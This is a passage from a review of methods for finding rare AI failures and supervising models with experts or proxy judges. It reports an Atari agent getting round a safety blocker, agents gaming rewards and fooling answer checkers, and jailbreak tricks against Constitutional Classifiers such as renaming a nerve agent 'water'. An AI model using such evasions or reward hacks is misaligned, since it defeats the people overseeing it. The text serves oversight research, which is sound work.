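where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Larger values exaggerate the difference between them and make the failure common. The researchers label about 1,000 outputs at one such value, calculate from the failing outputs how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extend a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to −1.

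In one case the model had to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. In 41 tests of the method, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. This is a good record for such a long extrapolation, but the method is sensitive to the slope. When the extrapolation runs from 12% down to 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6. Pernice and Aranguri use a similar extrapolation in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, but fit the line to labels from several points.

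Other methods split a rare event into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This requires a score that rises as a failure gets closer. Uesato and colleagues rejected such methods because their humanoid either fell or didn't, with no score in between. A language model's internal activity may provide one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this activity to identify half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and use more of their samples to continue those answers.

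Developers also need to forecast failures on requests they haven't seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test request's chance of causing a failure, take the ten highest, and extrapolate to estimate the highest chance among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method requires test requests that come from the same source as the real ones. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that such forecasts usually err on the high side, which is safer, but can be too low when the test set misses a rare type of request that often causes failures.

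Most of these studies used automatic judges. A simple program can recognise an unsafe password comparison, but Angell and colleagues relied on language models, whose mistakes affect the estimate. When only a specialist can recognise the failures, labelling 1,000 outputs at a minute each would take them about 17 hours, while labelling the 300,000 that a clean random sample requires would take 5,000 hours. If even 17 hours is too much, the specialist should start with the outputs that carry the largest weights, including those the automatic judge passed as harmless, because one mistake among these can change the estimate more than hundreds of mistakes elsewhere.

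## Guiding a system without causing the harm being tested for

An expert can label stored outputs at any time. If a classifier misreads an archived X-ray, for example, the mistake harms nobody before the expert labels it. But if a robot arm hits a worker, the worker is hurt before anyone can label the failure, and nobody would allow 1,000 such injuries to collect training data.

The problem is especially severe in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. An agent that has no information about cliffs must drive off one before it can learn to avoid them. A person can prevent this by stopping dangerous actions just before they happen, or by judging the agent's behaviour in a simulation, where a crash hurts nobody.

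### Blocking the dangerous action

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) puts a person between the agent and its environment. At every step, the agent proposes an action. If the person considers it catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training, they substitute a safe action and the agent receives a penalty. The program records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the blocker learns from these records to imitate the person. Once the blocker does well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

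The team tested this on three Atari games and defined one kind of event in each as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so they could react. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
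| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so the results for Pong and Space Invaders are impressive. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but at that rate the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames of play.

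The researchers chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment, but many accidents can't be prevented that late. A point lost in Pong often results from a mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and a car that enters an icy bend too fast may crash whatever the driver does next. In such cases, the overseer would have to recognise the danger much sooner.

A penalty without blocking doesn't work either. In one comparison, a person first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions. The blocking then ended, and the agent received large penalties for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. Once it was avoiding the zone, it got no more practice at doing so, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic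 action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always choose its most probable action. An agent therefore needs a blocker for as long as it is learning.

### Why the blocker must be robust

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level instead of facing the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably let these deaths through because this position looked different from the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

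The agent could defeat the blocker without understanding it, because it tried actions at random and the reward reinforced any that got through. Training was in effect an adversarial search against the blocker that ran for millions of steps. The blocker therefore has to be robust in every situation the agent can reach, including many that the overseer never saw. Checking local robustness around the recorded frames probably wouldn't have exposed this failure, because the corner was too unlike them.

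Testing on held-out records is also weak evidence. The Pong blocker learned from only 120 catastrophes. Even if it had caught all of another 120 held out for testing, its true miss rate could have been as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The blocker did stop every catastrophe, including those attempted by an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone, but that zone is a strip of the screen and easy to learn.

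To repair the blocker in Road Runner, the researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, partly by looking at frames where the blocker's output differed from the label. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

### What watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

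where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Training the blocker took this little human time because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. A blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is safer.

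Harder games would also take longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges, and it may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. The team estimates that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that Pong required, watching would take two and a half years without a break.

One remedy is to use an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. This could save a lot of time, but the program that decides when to call must detect every new danger, which is as hard as the blocker's job.

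### Judging behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that shows people simulated failures instead of real ones. It first trains a simulator on recorded behaviour. A program then uses the simulator to compose short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model, made up of several networks, learns to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. The agent acts in the real environment only after this, choosing actions that the reward model rates highly.

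The program composes each sequence $\tau$ by maximising

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the sequence's probability according to the simulator. The term $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and the program uses four versions of it. It looks for sequences on which the networks disagree, sequences unlike those already labelled, sequences with the highest predicted reward and sequences with the lowest. High predicted rewards can reveal bad behaviour that the reward model mistakes for good, which the agent would otherwise go on to exploit. Low ones provide examples of danger that ordinary behaviour would seldom produce. A larger λ keeps the sequences more realistic.

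In one experiment, the agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on positions the agent had reached in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

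This is more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the researchers designed the task so that the other methods would rarely encounter the trap. They also set λ to zero, so the program could request labels for any point on the map without working out how the agent would get there. A program with access to the true rewards supplied the labels in place of a person. The simulator learned from random actions, which could be dangerous on a real machine. Reddy and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many later tasks, which would spread this risk across them but not remove it.

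*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random actions and artificial labels with human ones. The agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it can fall off the edge. The simulator learned from recordings of twenty contractors, who each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. Contractors then watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each one, which rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near danger. Drawing the 700 curves took 10 hours, which brought the total human work to 170 hours.

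Training an agent with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. The team had made little effort to prevent them and expects that rewarding contractors for care would bring the number close to zero. That is plausible in a video game, but an industrial version of the method would still begin with people operating a dangerous machine for many hours. The ReQueST agent also performed worse, eating two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

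In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent learned to push them apart, which gave it a high reward without eating apples. ReQueST's agent learned from the contractors' curves instead and was the only one that could do the task. This protection depends on people recognising tampering, and the team warns that they may not be able to do so with more capable systems.

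### When the simulator is wrong

A label for a simulated failure is useful only if the simulation resembles what would really happen. Rahtz and colleagues had to restrict where the agent started in the arena with the blocks, because the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible in the first frame. A contractor could label such a clip correctly and still train the reward model on a danger that didn't exist.

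Ideally, the team would have run the finished agent in the simulator and released it only if it behaved safely there. It couldn't do this because its simulators didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. Running the agent in the real arena was therefore still a test of its safety. Generated video has improved greatly since 2022, which should help, but realistic video is useful for this test only if it also predicts what the real robot would do, such as where it would fall.

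Some dangers also give no warning that a person could label. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor does no harm until it opens its gripper and the cup breaks. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the simulator with plastic cups and hoping it generalises to porcelain ones.

Speed would be another obstacle on a real robot. The agent planned by simulating 128 possible futures at a time, and an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes with 50 computers working in parallel.

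### Intervening on real robots

Recent work on robot arms has mostly kept the person beside the machine. In HIL-SERL, a common baseline, the operator takes over the controls when the robot gets into difficulty, and the robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts.

*UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, and an 8.6% rise in average success rate. This is good progress, but the 57% refers to the share of robot steps during which a person was steering. If that share fell from 30% to 13%, the operator would steer less than half as much but might still have to watch all the time to know when to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that human-in-the-loop methods have generally relied on the operator to watch, decide when to intervene and make the correction. Its system gives these jobs to a second learned agent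 and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. The reduction in steering is therefore clearer than any reduction in watching. The second agent resembles the Atari blocker, so it needs to be robust for the same reason.

Human corrections can be unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight experienced teleoperators supervised a robot on three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their actions were better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The operators may have been right that something was wrong without knowing how best to fix it. RLIF, a method that *UniIntervene++* describes, can still learn from such interventions because it treats the start of each one as a negative reward and doesn't assume that the correction was nearly optimal.

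*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned, and that letting a robot explore within safe limits often worked better than correcting it frequently. Under the researchers' protocol, the operator lets the robot continue after a severe deviation until time runs out, and demonstrates the whole task after five failed attempts in a row. The researchers admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly in practice. The protocol also makes sense only where physical limits already prevent serious damage, because an operator can't safely let a robot explore next to someone's hand.

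### Harm to the people who judge

Moving failures into a simulator protects bystanders but can make the work worse for the people who label the failures. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' task as extremely monotonous, and a delay in the interface gave some contractors mild motion sickness. They recommend good pay, unlimited breaks and many people working short sessions. These measures would probably improve the data too, since some contractors spent whole recordings standing almost still or walking in a straight line.

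Like red-teamers, labellers may also have to read violent or abusive material, which can do more serious harm. A search like ReQueST's could increase their exposure, because it looks for the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward. This is harmless when labellers see a cartoon cliff, but the same search applied to a chatbot would show them the most disturbing answers it could find. Each session should therefore include only a limited number of such cases, even if each label is useful for training the model.

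### Knowledge that the expert cannot share

An expert's knowledge can be dangerous to share. A company may need to detect conversations that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but the people best able to recognise them work for governments and have to keep secrets. A full specification of what to look for could also help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic tried to solve this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began red-teaming Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024. After a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's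 staff to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to reveal its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from examples the agency supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle. This arrangement is attractive because an expert can say that a verdict is wrong without explaining why.

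Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-flag rate could be nearly 4% even with no false flags among those 80. Even a 1% rate would matter in real use, producing 1,000 false flags for every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

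The classifier did produce false positives once Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Another program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless.

The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts, and a real attacker would try to sound like a student. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The 94.8% therefore measures accuracy on clear cases, not robustness against people who reword their questions until one gets through. Finding the questions that get through would take an adversarial search, with the NNSA's experts judging the results.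 If a failure involved a danger that the agency had kept off its list, the experts could mark the classifier's verdict as wrong, but Anthropic might not know what to change.

The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's relations with the government. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The following month, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). If the agency withdraws, Anthropic can still run the classifier but loses the experts who checked its verdicts.

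## What stands in for an expert who is unavailable or unreliable

An expert may be unavailable or unreliable for several reasons. Some rare diseases have only a handful of specialists. A chatbot's safety filter has to decide before the reply reaches the user, which leaves no time for a person to review it. Experts may also disagree, so that a label depends on who gave it. Or the task may be beyond any expert, as when a model writes a program too long for anyone to read.

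A proxy oracle is a model, a group of models or a set of rules that takes the expert's place. Whether it can help depends on why it is needed. If experts are scarce, engineers can test the proxy against the labels the experts had time to give. If experts are too slow, they can put their knowledge into rules or training data beforehand. If experts disagree, a proxy that reproduces the majority's answer hides the disagreement without settling it. If nobody can do the task reliably, there are no trustworthy labels for testing the proxy, so its mistakes could go unnoticed for a long time.

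### Groups of models

The simplest substitute for an expert is a vote among several models. The vote that Afzal and colleagues used missed more than half of the false alarms on MNIST.

Votes look attractive because people tend to assume that voters err independently. Suppose nine classifiers read X-rays for fractures, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 98% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time, no more often than a single classifier, if all nine always make the same mistakes.

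Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judge other models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If $n$ voters all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 3.5, the same as the team's own estimate. Recruiting more judges of the same sort soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

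The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. This approach still needs an expert, but only for the small set.

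### A proxy with the model's own blind spots

A vote is less informative when the voters share errors, but errors that the proxy shares with the model under test do more damage, because the proxy then misses the failures that the loop is meant to find.

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture and gets 100 of them wrong. A proxy that is also right 90% of the time classifies the same X-rays and flags those where it disagrees with the model. With only two possible answers, the model and the proxy agree whenever both are wrong, so the proxy misses those errors. The table compares a proxy whose errors are independent of the model's with one that makes 60 of the same errors as the model.

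| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that the proxy flags | 90 | 40 |
| Model's errors that the proxy misses | 10 | 60 |
| Right answers that the proxy flags | 90 | 40 |
| Cases on which the two agree | 820 | 920 |

An expert who reviews only the flagged cases finds 90 errors with the first proxy and 40 with the second, because the second raises fewer flags. The second proxy therefore makes the model look better than it is. The expert can't detect this from the flagged cases, since half the flags are correct with either proxy, or from an ordinary test set, where both proxies score 90%.

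Leaving the expert out altogether is worse. If engineers retrain the model until it matches the proxy on every X-ray, checking it against the proxy will show no errors, but the model will make the proxy's 100 errors instead of its own.

A standard measure of this overlap is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

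Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. For two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first proxy in the table has a $c_{\text{obs}}$ of 0.82, so $k$ is 0. The second has 0.92, so $k$ is 0.56.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure for questions with more than two answers, where two models can be wrong in different ways. They then tested whether language models favour answers from models that resemble them. Nine models, without an answer key, marked written answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice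 versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it marked averaged 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, since a good judge resembles good models more than bad ones. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, still large enough to distort a ranking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

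Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These were downloadable models from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for today's best models, although the 2026 result on accurate judges is consistent with it. Switching to another type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that both kinds erred in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other improved the results only slightly.

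The practical remedy is to have an expert check some of the cases on which the model and the proxy agree. In the example, the second proxy agrees with the model on 920 X-rays, of which 60 are wrong. A random sample of 45 of them has a 95% chance of containing at least one shared error. Checking the sample takes an expert less than half an hour at 30 seconds per X-ray. Reviewing every flagged case would not reveal any of these shared errors.

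### Graders that follow a rubric

A rubric is an expert's written list of what a good answer to a question should contain, and a language model checks each new answer against it. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies this method to conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and assigned points to each, with negative points for dangerous advice. The model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

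Rubrics can save experts a lot of time. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, with about 80 hours of physicians' time allotted. A language model then applied the rubrics' 1,022 criteria to three answers from each of 18 chatbots, producing about 55,000 verdicts. A physician spending 30 seconds on each verdict would have needed about 460 hours.

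Language models used as graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines false and missed detections into a number between 0 and 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the benchmark's original grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, reports a similar pattern for complex reasoning. However, matching the level of agreement among physicians is an undemanding standard, because the physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

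Newer graders appear to do better than physicians, but their scores are not directly comparable. Hisada and colleagues tested nine model configurations against 997 final verdicts, and all scored between 0.795 and 0.851. Two physicians scored 0.756 when compared with each other rather than with the final verdicts.

The published numbers allow a rough correction. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and a panel settled the other 24.4%. A criterion is either met or not, so whenever the physicians disagreed, one of them matched the panel. Each physician therefore matched the panel on half of the disputed criteria, on average. If the panel left the agreed verdicts alone, the average physician matched the final verdict 75.6% + 12.2% = 87.8% of the time, which is probably slightly better than the best model. This calculation favours the physicians because their own verdicts helped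 determine the final ones. A fair comparison would need a third physician who had no part in setting the final verdicts.

Agreement with clinicians also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. Agreement can be much higher on narrow questions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites agreement between 68% and 99% on eight aspects of safety, although raw agreement is easily high when nearly every answer is safe. A grader therefore needs a separate check against physicians for each criterion, using a test with enough bad answers to show whether it detects them.

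### Errors that the rubric doesn't mention

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still miss a serious error, because rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by planting one clinical error in an answer and having the same grader score the answer with and without it. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Twelve clinically trained reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

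On all three medical benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie between the original and the version with the error. Each benchmark's overall score is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so a grader choosing at random would get 0.5. HealthBench did best, with 0.599. A rubric would get about the same result if, for example, it scored the original higher in 30% of pairs, scored the version with the error higher in 10%, and tied them in the other 60%.

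Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least, although the clinical reviewers agreed strongly that these could change treatment. Rubrics can miss such errors because an answer that recommends the right drug at a hundred times the right dose still meets a criterion that requires only the right drug. Rubrics did best when a criterion named the fact that the error changed. In a separate test with rubrics this detailed, removing the criteria about specific facts raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 3.6% to 39%.

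Looking up each claim in an answer can catch some of the errors that a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, and it identified about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims as unsupported in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, so some of the flags may be correct, but an expert who had to look into all of them would save little time.

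The rubric can also be wrong. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its criteria gave points for including Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues used a plain translation of these criteria, none of 54 answers written for a Japanese user earned the points. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did. The grader applied the criteria as written both times. More than a third of the problems the physicians corrected were in the original English rubrics, including one that deducted eight points for correct first aid.

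These mistakes are at least easy to inspect, because they are all in a written list. An expert would find the missing criteria by reading a sample of answers without the rubric and noting anything dangerous before seeing the score. This again uses a small amount of expert time where the proxy detects no problem.

### Rules that experts write once

A rubric grader still needs time to read each answer and apply each criterion. When a decision has to be almost instant, experts can write general rules in advance, and a language model can use them to generate training data for a fast classifier. Anthropic announced this method, Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues later improved the filters it produced.

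The process starts with a written list, called the constitution, of what the system may and may not discuss. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the list to generate many requests and replies of each kind, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known attacks. One classifier learns from these to recognise forbidden requests and another to recognise forbidden replies. A contractor supplies additional harmless requests so that the classifiers don't block too much. If somebody discovers a new attack, the staff can change the list and generate new data.

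Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 artificial attacks. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute use by 23.7%. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations this could be due to chance. These are good results, but programs generated both the test attacks and the training data. If the same kind of attack is missing from both, the test can't reveal the omission.

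People then found attacks that the artificial ones had missed. In a public demonstration, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, but by the seventh day four participants had answers to all eight questions, one of them using a single strategy that worked on every question. Successful tricks included codes, role play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". A classifier that has learned what forbidden text looks like may miss this last trick, whereas a chemist would notice the substitution because the procedure would make no sense for water.

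Attack success rates also don't show how often a classifier agrees with an expert. Anthropic has that figure for its nuclear classifier, but only for clear, artificial cases. The language model that marked answers in the public demonstration unexpectedly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question.

Other developers have tried to make the rules more precise. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), each rule states the harmful behaviour and the legitimate uses closest to it, such as journalism or support for victims, before any data exist. This should help most near the boundary, where a list of forbidden topics gives little guidance. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which deals with Portuguese legal messages, reverses the usual order of labelling. A program draws up the facts of an imaginary message, such as its deadline and possible sanction, fixed rules calculate the labels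 from those facts, and the program then generates text to match. The labels are right unless the text leaves out something the facts require, such as the deadline, much as some of GPT-3's paraphrases left out the injury they were supposed to describe.

Rules can also check a model's answers directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied programs that use rules to decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers, for instance because a model wrote "180 minutes" where the solution said "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and write their solutions in more varied ways.

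Asking a language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected fixed part of this. A model trained with rewards from this combination averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. Some language models with extra training as checkers did better on a fixed set of answers but were easier to exploit. The model in training learned to produce patterns that the checker accepted whether or not the answer was right. When the team tested such patterns deliberately, empty characters and garbled text fooled every checker that wrote out its reasoning, while checkers that gave only a verdict were more resistant.

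As with the Atari blocker, a good score on a fixed test isn't enough for a proxy that supplies rewards or labels during training. The proxy also needs its own adversarial search, with an expert to judge what the search finds.

### Testing oversight when nobody knows the answer

All these proxies depend on labels, rubrics or rules written by someone who knew the right answer. If a task is too hard for every available expert, researchers can't tell whether a method of overseeing the model works, because they have no correct answers to score it against.

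Sandwiching gets around this by using a task that has experts and withholding their answers from the participants. The AI model knows more about the subject than the participants but less than the experts, hence the name. The participants work with the model to answer questions, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. If a method lets non-experts match experts in this setting, it might also help experts oversee a model that knows more than they do.

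Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions outside their own field and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong, and with its help they did better than either the model alone or people without it. This was encouraging, but nobody had trained the model to mislead them, so its errors were ordinary ones that a careful person could sometimes catch. The best models have since reached expert level on exam questions like these, so a new test would need harder ones.

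Later work goes beyond chat by using critique and debate. In critique, a second model points out flaws in the first one's answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers hope that judging a specific objection is easier than finding the flaw oneself. Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that people who couldn't read the story they were asked about chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

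*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people also judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from a single model. This is a harder case for debate because many people already have firm opinions about such claims.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, gives much less reason for optimism. The team had models of different strengths play games in which one oversees the other, and estimated how the overseer's chance of success falls as the gap in strength grows. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player in chess would expect to score about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate. It succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, such as finding a backdoor that the stronger model had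 hidden in a program. These numbers are only rough guides, because they come from fitted curves and involve no human judges, but even the debate result is far from a guarantee.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and the evidence. This suggests that an assistant in the robustness loop should show the expert which part of an image or answer needs attention, but not its own label.

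Another possibility is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it will outperform its teacher. Goel and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they trained on labels from smaller models, which averaged 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. However, the teachers were "weak" only in size. They had already trained on the task and started out more accurate than their students, so the experiment doesn't cover tasks that are too hard for the teacher.

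Correlated error also limits critique and debate. Two copies of one model probably overlook the same flaws, in which case neither points them out to the judge.

### Experts who disagree or get tired

An available expert can also be unreliable. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians from HealthBench to find the sources of disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so looking for a few bad graders would help little here.

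Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something important. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases without any uncertainty, so physicians can apparently agree that a question is open. Giving experts the patient's history, or whatever else a case lacks, may therefore be cheaper than hiring more experts. It wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, since missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

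Experts sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with abnormal cells that were not clearly cancer, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A simple way to measure this inconsistency is to show an expert a few earlier cases again without saying so. A label that the expert often reverses shouldn't be treated as certain in training.

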